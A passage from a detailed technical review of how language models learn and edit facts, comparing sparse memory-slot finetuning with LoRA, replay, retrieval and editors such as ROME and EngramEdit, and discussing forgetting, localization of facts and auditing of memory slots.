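Adding memory beside the block raised the exam score by 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full finetuning. It lowered the TriviaQA score by 0.4 points, while LoRA lowered it by 6.3 and full finetuning by 9.3.

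Some of this difference in forgetting is expected, because the methods learned different amounts. If LoRA's losses shrank in proportion to its gains, a LoRA run that stopped at a gain of 2.5 points would lose about 3.4 points on TriviaQA, still well above the sparse method's 0.4. With the trainable scale, the sparse method gained 3.4 points and lost 3.3, while LoRA would lose about 4.7 for the same gain. On this estimate, the sparse method keeps an advantage, but the advantage shrinks as it learns more. The estimate is crude, because forgetting needn't be proportional to learning. Gupta and colleagues also scored only 1,000 questions per test, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.5 points, although using the same questions for every method makes the comparisons somewhat more precise.

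Replacing the feed-forward blocks worked badly. It discarded three pretrained blocks with about 39 million parameters in total, and 50,000 responses were evidently too few to train the new layers to reproduce what those blocks did. Perplexity rose by about 26% with both TF-IDF and KL slot selection, which suggests that most of the damage came from the replacement. Adding the memory's output to the feed-forward block's output avoids this problem. Gupta and colleagues initially multiplied the memory's output by 0.01, so the model began almost unchanged.

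Gupta and colleagues write that this agrees with a finding by Lin and colleagues that overwriting pretrained blocks is too destructive. But Lin and colleagues didn't test that, because their memory model had its memory layer throughout pretraining.

The initial training of the memory layers also makes the good result harder to interpret. Perplexity with the added memory ended slightly below that of the original model, and the exam questions are unlikely to have improved predictions on Wikipedia text. Perhaps the assistant responses used in the initial training improved them, and this gain hid some later forgetting. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of this first stage from that of updating few slots.

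The same group's April 2026 paper adds little to this evidence. Goyal and colleagues replaced blocks in the same Qwen model and reported their results mostly as curves. With sparse memory finetuning, the model learned the target questions within a few hundred steps, while with full finetuning it learned little and its GSM8K loss rose. That makes full finetuning a weak baseline here, and they didn't test LoRA. They also name HellaSwag as the target task in one place and TriviaQA in another.

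Lin and colleagues found that the sparse method could match the baselines' learning with much less forgetting, while Gupta and colleagues found that it reduced both forgetting and learning. The obvious explanation is that a model makes better use of memory it has had since pretraining, but the studies also differ in table size, optimizer and task, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

### Larger models and skills

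Both of these models are very small by current standards, and it isn't clear how forgetting changes with size. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. But *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that among small models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less, because they had more unused capacity. A model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had so little unused capacity that it couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. If large models forget less, sparse updates have less forgetting to prevent.

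Results from larger models mostly concern n-gram memory. *When to Adapt* (Hou and Wang, 2026) added an n-gram memory for news or medical questions to Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the models kept between 99.4% and 100.1% of their average performance on other tasks. Wu trained a far larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to inflect words in seven languages, which tests a skill rather than a list of facts. The experiment also included two LoRA baselines. For the first, Wu trained a single LoRA on all seven languages in sequence. For the second, Wu trained a new LoRA for each language and merged it into the backbone before starting the next.

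| Method | Accuracy on all seven languages at the end | Average change since learning each language | Math accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| N-gram rows only | 56.9% | −7.3 points | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| One LoRA throughout | 65.8% | −11.7 points | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| New LoRA per language | 69.0% | −7.0 points | 73.4% | 85.9% |

Updating the n-gram rows protected general abilities. The n-gram version still solved every code problem that the original model had solved, while the two LoRA baselines failed seven and six of them. But it learned the languages less well. After training on Navajo, it got 6 of 64 test words right, against 23 for each LoRA baseline. It had less to forget, so its fall of 7.3 points overstates its retention. Measured by loss on the earlier languages, it forgot as much as the single LoRA and nearly twice as much as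 the merged LoRAs.

The changes in math accuracy come mostly from how the answers were formatted. The original model failed 57 math problems, and in 56 of them the grading program couldn't read its final answer. The single LoRA raised the number of unreadable answers to 96, and the merged LoRAs cut it to 33.

A better argument for the table is that its effects barely built up over successive updates. Wu measured how far the model's internal state on math problems had moved from the original. With n-gram rows, it had moved by 25% after the first language and 26% after the seventh, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. The single LoRA had moved it by 97% and the merged LoRAs by 64%. If the pattern held over hundreds of updates, the table would be the safest place to keep writing, but seven updates are too few to be confident that it would hold.

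Wu didn't rank the rows, so the experiment doesn't directly test sparse memory finetuning. It used a single seed and the same learning rate for all three methods, and that rate may have been too low for the table. In a follow-up, Wu wrote to the table without gradients. Accuracy on earlier languages changed by about half a point or less, but the model got slightly fewer test words right after the writes than before them. So far there's good evidence that sparse updates can add facts, but much weaker evidence that they can teach skills.

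### What the held-out tests can miss

Lin and colleagues looked for forgetting on three tests and Gupta and colleagues on two, which leaves many abilities unchecked.

Even a test on the right subject can miss damage if it measures only loss. In Wu's experiment, the single LoRA lowered the loss on correct math solutions by 0.10, but the model failed 47 problems it had solved before and solved only 8 it had previously failed. The loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of a fixed solution, given the correct tokens before it. When the model writes its own solution, an early change in format affects everything that follows. Perplexity has the same weakness, as does Lin and colleagues' GSM8K test, which measured only loss.

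Held-out tests can also exaggerate forgetting, as Palit and colleagues found with their invented biographies. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes other studies in which an old task was fairly easy to recover by retraining only the output layers. Some of the 89% fall under full finetuning may therefore reflect knowledge that the model still had but no longer expressed. That would matter less for comparing methods, since a user gets the same wrong answers whether the knowledge is lost or only unexpressed.

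### Replaying old data

Neither of the main studies included *replay*, which means mixing old training data with the new. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because replay is the standard remedy for forgetting. According to Transformer, AI companies already use it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, concludes that sparse updates consistently reduce forgetting, but calls access to old data "the most reliable forgetting-mitigation strategy currently available".

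Lin and colleagues object that replay doesn't scale. The more a model has learned, the more it has to rehearse, and modern models go through several rounds of training, each with its own data to preserve.

Recent results make this objection less convincing. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) trained models on half a billion tokens of books, math, code or German. When they drew a quarter of those tokens from the original pretraining data instead, forgetting fell by about 70%, and the models kept about 94% of their gain on the new material. The experiment also gives some indirect support for sparse designs, because a dense model forgot 21% more than a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward parameters.

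Marek and colleagues showed that a developer doesn't even need to keep the old data, because a language model can generate a substitute. They minimize

L = L_new + λ · KL(p_original ‖ p_current)

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL term measures, on the replayed text, how far the current model's predictions have moved from those of the original. The penalty doesn't require the model to learn anything from the replayed text. It only holds the predictions where they were.

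They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue, which produced text such as medical abstracts and Python programs. With the penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Generated text worked as well as another developer's pretraining data. However, when they trained on that other data with the ordinary loss, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, perhaps because it was learning a second new body of text.

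Replay does require extra computation. In most of their experiments, Marek and colleagues paired each batch of new data with a batch of replay data, which roughly doubles the computation per training step. Sparse memory finetuning uses its background corpus only once, before training. Replay also can't help a model that has run out of capacity, whereas a large memory table adds capacity.

These replay experiments used millions of tokens of new text rather than one fact at a time, and none included a memory layer. The evidence for replay is stronger when there is a large amount of new text, but we don't yet know which method would do better on a stream of single facts. A developer could also use both by adding the replay penalty to the loss while training only the selected slots.

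### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. *RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) both found that this causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning, in which the model trains on answers that someone else supplies. The likely reason is that the training text is *on-policy*, meaning the model being trained wrote it, so the model's behavior doesn't need to change as much.

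The two papers disagree on how well this explanation fits. *RL's Razor* reports that the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicts how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the drop on other tasks. It also found that supervised training caused less forgetting when the answers came from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the source of the answers matters as well as the algorithm.

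Neither paper tested memory layers, and reinforcement learning is poorly suited to teaching new facts. One of the algorithms in *RL's Razor* amounts to sampling answers from the model and training on the correct ones. A model that hasn't learned the name of the cat in *Rising Damp* will almost never answer "Vienna", so this algorithm would have almost no correct answers to train on. For coding or reasoning, where a model already succeeds sometimes, reinforcement learning is a serious alternative to sparse memory finetuning.

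### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation is a simpler option for facts. A program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. This changes no parameters, so the model can't forget anything. A developer can update a fact by editing a document.

Lin and colleagues accept that retrieval is the natural solution today for the tasks they tested. They defend their method as a step toward models that improve at skills like coding, where it's hard to say which stored passage would help. The goal is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it, and Wu's results on word inflection aren't encouraging. Goyal and colleagues give more practical reasons for storing facts in parameters. Retrieval works only as well as the search does, and it makes each answer slower and the system more complicated.

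The two approaches can also work together. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested how well LoRA can store facts and concludes that LoRA is "rarely a standalone solution" but can usefully complement retrieval. Memory slots may also complement retrieval, but none of the experiments on sparse memory finetuning has compared the two on the same facts.

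## Whether a fact can be traced to particular slots

With retrieval, a developer can point to the sentence an answer came from. Memory slots are numbered, so a program can record which ones the model reads to answer a question. But the model reads many slots for each question, and the record doesn't show which of them hold the answer.

### Four relations between a slot and a fact

The claim that a slot "stores" the name of the cat in *Rising Damp* could mean any of these:

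- The model *reads* the slot when someone asks about the cat.
- Training *changed* the slot when the model learned the name.
- The slot is *sufficient*: a change to it alone can change the answer.
- The slot is *necessary*: the model loses the answer if someone switches the slot off.

Suppose a model answers "Vienna" whenever its memory layer pushes toward that word with a strength above 1. Training has stored a push of 1.2 in each of slots 2, 3 and 4, and the model reads slots 1, 2 and 3 when given the question about the cat. Slot 1 is an old slot that helps the model predict that a name comes next. Without it, the model gives no name.

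| Slot | Read | Changed | Sufficient | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no |

Slot 4 changed because the model read it while processing one of the training sentences, but the model doesn't read it when answering this question. Switching off either slot 2 or slot 3 leaves a push of 1.2, which is still enough to produce the answer, so testing one slot at a time finds neither necessary. Switching off both removes the answer. If training had instead written 0.6 into each of these two slots, the model would give the same answer, but both slots would be necessary.

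Slot 1 is necessary even though it contains nothing about the cat. It is also sufficient, because a developer could edit it to favor "Lisbon" strongly enough to outweigh the other two slots.

### Slots shared by a question and its paraphrases

If training changes only slot values, the model can learn an answer only when the training sentences and the later question share at least one trainable slot. Lin and colleagues looked for these shared slots by taking those that the model reads for every training paraphrase of a fact and for the question. They call these slots the *core set*. It typically contains 100 to 500 slots, far fewer than the thousands that the model reads for a whole batch.

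They also looked for the smallest number of trained slots that let the model answer correctly, and print three examples:

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trained slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| How long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned | 477 | 25 |
| The name of the cat in *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The lowest setting in their main sweep was 25, so fewer may have been enough for the first two.

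The TF-IDF ranking chooses which slots to train without access to the question. Even so, the chosen slots tended to appear at the same places in a sentence as the core set, often where a name begins or ends. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from inspecting a few sentences with tokens shaded by slot count. Lin and colleagues give no figure for how much the two sets overlap.

The core set is also a rough guide to where a fact is. It isn't corrected for ordinary use, so it includes any slot that the model reads for nearly every sentence. It also leaves out a slot that the model reads for the question and 63 of 64 paraphrases, but not for the last one. Lin and colleagues don't report how many slots the same paraphrases share with an unrelated question, which would be a useful comparison.

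Training changed only the 25 slots, so changing them was enough to produce the answer. Another 25 might have worked too, and Lin and colleagues didn't switch off any of the trained slots to see whether the answer depended on them. All of this concerns facts the model had just learned, not facts from pretraining.

### Switching slots off

Cai and colleagues tested necessity directly on an n-gram memory, after making 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Their method, EngramEdit, computes changes to the memory that make the model more likely to give the new answer. It attaches each change to one n-gram and adds it to whatever the table returns for that n-gram, so the researchers could switch the changes off and leave the original table in place.

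The edited model preferred the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts, some used for the edits and some reworded. Switching off the updates for the fact in question, 4.7 on average, removed that preference on 5,228 of the 5,850. Switching off all 9,253 updates had almost the same effect. The remaining 622 prompts probably didn't need the edit, because the unedited model had already preferred the new answer on about a tenth of all prompts.

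As a control, switching off the same number of randomly chosen updates for other facts caused no prompt to fail. This control is weak because an update can't affect a prompt that doesn't contain its n-gram, so most of the random updates couldn't have changed the result. Switching off other parts of the memory that the prompt does read would be more informative.

When the fact's updates were turned off, the model on average went back to preferring the old answer. The updates were therefore necessary for the new answer, but they hadn't replaced the old one. It was still stored in the original table or the backbone, and the experiment doesn't show which.

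*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports a similar test on a memory made of units called experts. It found that a single expert carried 93% to 98% of the weight when the model recalled a fact, and that intervening on the wrong expert left recall intact. The model also used the same expert when the fact was one step in a two-step question. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that this expert is the only part of the model that carries the information.

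Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's entire memory and left the backbone unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score, and the least on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage in the prompt, it kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

That conclusion may be too strong. The model had never run without its memory during training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The table may also help the model recognize names, while the backbone holds many of the facts about them. The gate opens strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", and one of the memory modules sits in the second layer, where the model has only begun to combine words. If the backbone can't identify the person in a question,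 it can't retrieve the facts it holds about them. Reading comprehension would suffer less, because the passage supplies the facts. Much of the table would then be necessary in the same way as slot 1.

### The dispute over localization and editing

The idea of locating a fact before editing it is older than the recent work on memory layers. ROME, a widely used editing method for ordinary transformers, changes one matrix in one feed-forward block. Its designers chose the layer with the help of *causal tracing*, which works like this:

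1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the internal state from the first run at one place in the network. If the probability recovers, that place carried information about the answer.

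The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If copying in one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect predicts where an edit will succeed. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at a range of layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

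ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the result held for three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, where tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. One of those kinds of edit was erasure, which lowers the probability of the correct answer and is where one would most expect a fact's location to matter.

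Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, since a transformer builds up its answer over many layers. They don't reject causal tracing, which in their view shows where the network carries a piece of information but not where best to intervene.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthened the objection. They tried to make a model with 7 billion parameters more truthful by intervening on 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, the 16 heads that best distinguished true from false answers did much better than random ones. But when they searched for the best possible intervention at each location, random heads often did just as well, and about as well as finetuning across all the attention layers. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough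 alone. Truthfulness is a general behavior rather than a single fact, but the same reasoning applies to facts. A successful edit shows that changing one location is enough to change the model's answer, but changing many other locations may work too.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about removing knowledge. After running controlled experiments, they rejected the assumption that modifying the parameters identified with a piece of knowledge effectively removes it.

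Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that where an edit is made can matter under harder tests. They changed the sport that three models associated with particular athletes. When they chose the layers by causal tracing and similar methods, the edits were often no better than training the whole model. They then edited only the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes easy to detect in the model's internal state. These edits held up better when the question was multiple-choice, and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half came back.

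Guo and colleagues think causal tracing tends to pick out the parts of the network that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, so an edit there leaves the fact itself in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly suggests that edits with ROME and its successor MEMIT may succeed by distorting the model's attention, without changing the stored fact.

In all these experiments, nobody knew where the facts really were. Comparing one tracing method with another doesn't solve this problem, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided it by choosing the locations before training. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

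They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and checked whether the unlearning methods had changed the right weights. The score is the probability that a random weight from the right set ranks above a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, although it stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. A much simpler method that was given the correct weights from the start scored 0.915. With this method, the model also leaked the fewest addresses after the researchers retrained it on other people's details. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, though, the simpler method protected against such retraining no better than the best existing method.

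The later work therefore suggests that the location of an edit matters little for getting a model to give a new answer, but matters more for keeping the old one from coming back. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Boglioni and colleagues' simple method used 15% of the eligible weights to cover all the people to be forgotten, so the result doesn't show that a single fact can be isolated.

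### Whether the objection applies to memory layers

The objection applies fully to facts learned in pretraining, which may be spread across the whole network. The return of the old answers showed that EngramEdit can succeed without changing the part of the network that stores them. A successful edit to a slot is therefore poor evidence that the slot held the original fact.

The objection is much weaker for a fact that a developer adds later while freezing everything except a few slots. The developer knows the location from the training procedure and doesn't have to infer it. Restoring the old values brings back the earlier model exactly, provided nothing else has changed since. Even so, the new values aren't the whole fact, because they produce "Vienna" only together with the keys that select them, the gate, and the later layers that turn the result into a word.

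Memory layers also differ from the networks that Hase and colleagues studied, where ROME can work at almost any layer because every layer processes every token. Writing to a memory slot doesn't affect a question that doesn't read the slot, and about 2% of the reworded prompts in the EngramEdit experiment read none of the updates for their fact. Li also found that a fact written into the wrong memory layer of an Engram model has no effect on the answer. So the slots that a question reads do predict where an edit can't work.

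It is still unclear whether the slots that contribute most to an answer are also the best ones to edit. A researcher could rank the slots the model reads for a question by how much turning each one off weakens the old answer, then compare edits to the top and bottom slots. If both worked equally well, the result of Hase and colleagues would also hold for memory layers. The experiments on memory layers described so far don't include this comparison.

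### What an audit of slots can establish

An auditor with access to the model could list the slots the model reads for a given prompt. With n-gram memory, the auditor can do this without running the model. In Li's models, one trigger phrase corresponds to about 16 rows. With learned-key memory, the auditor has to run the model and record its lookups.

After an update, the auditor could confirm that the backbone is identical and compare the old and new tables to see exactly which slots changed and by how much. The auditor could then search a large set of prompts for those that read a changed slot and test them for side effects. If only slot values have changed, the other prompts need no testing.

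The auditor could also switch slots off and observe the effect. Li traced the effects of a single write to an Engram table. The write opened the gate at the trigger phrase and added a value that favored the intended answer. On a test sentence, the model's internal state changed only at the trigger's position.

However, the auditor couldn't read a slot's contents as text. The numbers in a slot have no label and no link to the training documents that shaped them. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, write that learned memories such as Engram are "not directly inspectable or editable". Their rival design looks up readable text with links to its sources. EngramEdit, published three months later, shows that they were too pessimistic about editing, although it computes each change from the desired answer and doesn't decode what the table held before. Feldman and colleagues are largely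 right that these memories can't be inspected directly.

Memory slots may be partly decodable. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) examined parameter vectors in two ordinary language models by working out which words each vector makes more likely. Some vectors corresponded to recognizable concepts, and removing them removed the associated knowledge. An auditor could try the same on memory slots, but the gate makes a slot's contribution depend on the token that reads it. A list of likely words also doesn't identify a specific fact, since a slot that makes "Vienna" more likely might concern a sitcom cat or the capital of Austria.

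An auditor also couldn't show that no other parameters hold the fact. Switching off one slot at a time misses slots that can substitute for each other, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The model of Lin and colleagues can read 1,536 slots for a 12-token question, and those slots form about 1.2 million pairs. Even if the model stopped answering with the whole table off, the backbone might still hold the fact in a form that the model can't retrieve without the table. Brief retraining sometimes restores such knowledge, but the fact may still be there even when retraining doesn't restore it.

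## Changing a fact by rewriting shared slots

Lin and colleagues taught their model facts it didn't know, but a correction has to overcome an answer the model already gives. CounterFact, a standard test of knowledge editing, consists of invented corrections, such as changing the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

### Measuring an edit

CounterFact has prompts for each of the three usual measures:

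- *Efficacy*: the edit prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the edited model should prefer "English" to "French".
- *Generalization*: the model should also prefer "English" after "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language", a rewording that the editing method never gets to use.
- *Specificity*: the model should still prefer "French" after "The native language of Montesquieu is".

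The preferred answer is whichever of the two has the higher average log-probability per token, so an edit can count as a success even if the model would give a third answer when generating freely. ZsRE, another common test, is stricter because it scores the share of the right answer's tokens that the model ranks first, given the tokens before them. Its edits also supply true answers, such as the university that Watts Humphrey attended.

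High efficacy means little by itself. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which writes facts to a separate store, raised two models' accuracy on 200 questions from 0.5% to at least 99.5%, but the test used the same questions as the writing step.

Correcting a fact is harder than adding one because the old answer competes with the new one. Suppose the unedited model gives "French" a probability of 90% and "English" 1%. The edit has to raise the score of "English" by ln 90, or about 4.5, to match "French". If the model knew nothing about Darrieux and its best guess had a probability of 5%, a rise of 1.6 would be enough. If the edit adds 6 but only half of that carries over to a reworded prompt, the remaining rise of 3 is enough for a new fact but not for a correction, so the model reverts to the old answer.

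*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) shows mathematically that the usual edits to feed-forward blocks leave the old association in place and add a change that counteracts it. The n-gram edits by Cai and colleagues did the same, and the old answers came back once the updates were switched off.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Cai and colleagues' method, EngramEdit, borrows its basic recipe from ROME. An editor of this kind first searches for an internal vector that makes the model give the new answer, then solves for weights that produce that vector. In ROME, k* is the activation inside a feed-forward block at the last token of the subject, and v* is the block output that yields "English". The block's output matrix W then becomes

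Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) sets out. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The matrix C summarizes the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), solves for many edits together and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also projects the change onto directions nearly orthogonal to the keys of existing knowledge, so W's output for those keys barely changes.

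*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective for MEMIT that adds the error on old keys to the error on new ones. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) therefore appears to be mistaken in describing MEMIT as having no term that protects existing knowledge. But the protection is only as good as the sample of old keys. MEMIT and AlphaEdit typically use 100,000 samples, and Eskandar and colleagues put the preprocessing for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at about 56 hours on one A100 processor.

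### Why wording matters in an n-gram table

In an n-gram table, slots belong to runs of tokens, while a developer wants to change a fact.

LongCat-Flash-Lite, the model that Cai and colleagues edited, looks up runs of two, three and four tokens. Counting each word as one token, the edit prompt about Darrieux reads these slots at the end of her name:

- "Danielle Darrieux"
- "of Danielle Darrieux"
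- "tongue of Danielle Darrieux"

In the rewording, her name comes first, so the longer runs contain whatever came before it. An update to "tongue of Danielle Darrieux" has no effect there. An update to "Danielle Darrieux" works for both prompts, but it also affects every other sentence that includes her name. The problem is worse for short names. If the subject is Spain, the two-token slot might be "of Spain", which the model also reads when it processes a text about the king of Spain.

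Longer runs are therefore safer and shorter runs are more useful. Cai and colleagues measured this by allowing their method to update only certain lengths, with 2,000 CounterFact edits each time:

| Lengths updated | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 68.9% | 57.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 only | 90.3% | 83.2% | 86.6% |
| 2 only | 98.3% | 96.4% | 84.5% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |
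| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 74.6% |

Two-token runs alone produced almost all of the edits' effect. Adding single tokens, which occur in far more unrelated text, lowered specificity by more than ten points with no benefit. Four-token runs failed even on many of the edit prompts, probably because a name near the start of a prompt doesn't have enough tokens before it to make a run of four.

### How EngramEdit computes an update

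EngramEdit, published in October 2026, handles a batch of edits as follows.

1. The model writes four rewordings of each edit prompt. The instructions tell it to vary the words just before the subject, since those determine which longer runs the prompt contains. A filter removes rewordings that mention the old or new answer.
2. For each fact, an optimizer searches for a single vector δ. Added to the memory output at the last token of the subject, δ should make the new answer likely under all five wordings. Penalties keep δ small and limit how much it changes the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a".
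3. A matrix A records which wording reads which slot. Entry A_pj is 1 if wording p reads slot j, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program solves for all the slot updates in the batch together.

In LongCat-Flash-Lite the memory output is, up to a constant, a sum over the slots read, so wording p gets the sum of the updates to its slots. Let U be the matrix with one row u_j per slot, and B the matrix whose row for each wording is the δ of its fact. EngramEdit minimizes

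‖AU − B‖² + Σ_j λ_j ‖u_j‖²

which is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on large solutions. With Λ the diagonal matrix of the penalties λ_j, the solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

MEMIT solves a similar problem, with dense activations in place of the zeros and ones in A.

The penalties are higher for slots that unrelated text is likely to read. Cai and colleagues estimate this likelihood from the length of the run and its frequency in Wikipedia, because they can't observe it directly. Their settings give a rare four-token run a penalty of 0.06 and the most common two-token runs a penalty of 0.86. They also prove that the average squared change in memory output on unrelated text is at most s·Σ_j p_j‖u_j‖², where p_j is the probability that such text reads slot j and s is the largest number of edited slots that one position can read. This supports penalizing often-read slots,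 although the bound applies to the memory output, not the model's answers.

An example with single numbers instead of vectors shows the trade-off. Two wordings of a fact each need a change of 1. Both read slot 1, and each also reads a private slot.

| | All penalties 0.5 | Penalty on slot 1 raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Update to slot 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| Update to each private slot | 0.286 | 0.571 |
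| Total change for each wording | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| Shortfall from the target | 0.143 | 0.286 |

With equal penalties, slot 1 gets the larger update because both wordings read it. Raising its penalty moves most of the change into the private slots and doubles the shortfall. An unrelated text that reads slot 1 now shifts by 0.143 instead of 0.571. A new rewording that reads slot 1 but neither private slot shifts by the same reduced amount, so the penalty that protects other text also weakens the edit under unfamiliar wordings. Generating more rewordings helps because the update then reaches some of the slots that those unfamiliar wordings read.

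Solving for the whole batch also matters when two facts share slots. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux" and "The birthplace of Danielle Darrieux" differ only in their four-token runs, so they share some slots. If both facts are in the batch, their targets would change the shared slots in different ways, and the solution is a compromise. If two wordings read exactly the same slots but need different changes, no update can satisfy both.

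The implementation favors the method because each update applies only to one exact run of tokens, so unrelated runs that hash to the same row don't receive it. An editor that wrote directly to the hashed rows would have to deal with these collisions.

### Results after 2,000 edits

The most informative comparison is with direct slot finetuning, which trains the same kind of slot updates at the same position but uses ordinary gradient descent on the new answers. The table also includes MoEEdit, a method related to AlphaEdit for models whose feed-forward blocks consist of many separate experts. All scores are percentages, measured after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

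| Method | Rewordings | CounterFact: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | ZsRE: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| MoEEdit | 0 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Direct slot finetuning | 0 | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Direct slot finetuning | 4 | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 37.7 |
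| EngramEdit | 0 | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 38.5 |
| EngramEdit | 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

On CounterFact, both slot methods kept specificity within two points of the unedited model, while MoEEdit lost 23 points. Plain finetuning of the slots has the same advantage, so it comes from where the edits are stored. The choice of slots still matters. When Cai and colleagues finetuned the table rows read at every token of the prompt, specificity fell to 66.6% and generalization was only 40.7%. They edited the hashed rows in that version, so collisions may have contributed to the low scores.

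EngramEdit scored 97.0% on generalization, against 90.7% for direct slot finetuning with the same rewordings. The headline comparison puts finetuning at 59.1% because it gave the rewordings only to EngramEdit. EngramEdit's added complexity is clearly worthwhile on ZsRE, where it led by about 30 points in both efficacy and generalization. Finetuning may have done worse there because ZsRE requires the right tokens to rank first, while CounterFact only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

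Rewordings didn't help every editor. MoEEdit's efficacy on CounterFact fell from 99.1% to 80.7% when it used them.

Removing parts of EngramEdit gives a similar picture:

- Two rewordings were enough to raise generalization on CounterFact from 75.0% to 95.2%, and going from four to eight added only 0.2 points.
- Solving for each wording separately cut generalization on CounterFact from 97.0% to 72.8%, and efficacy on ZsRE from 97.3% to 57.4%.
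- Setting the extra penalty on busy slots to zero cost only about half a point on each CounterFact measure.

The last result is a little surprising because much of the method's theory concerns those penalties. Most of the protection probably comes from updating only slots tied to the subject's name, which the model reads for few of the test's unrelated prompts.

The comparison also has gaps. Cai and colleagues left out AlphaEdit because its update rule is designed for a single feed-forward matrix, and their model has many experts. They tested only one model, and their error bars cover variation between facts but not between runs.

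### Specificity on ZsRE

On ZsRE, EngramEdit has lower specificity than several baselines. UnKE, which retrains the experts in one layer, scored 49.9%, compared with 41.6% for the unedited model. This rise is odd because editing is supposed to leave unrelated answers unchanged. It can happen because specificity on ZsRE is accuracy on unrelated questions, so an edit that turns a wrong answer into a right one raises the score.

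Cai and colleagues separated the two effects on 11,379 unrelated questions:

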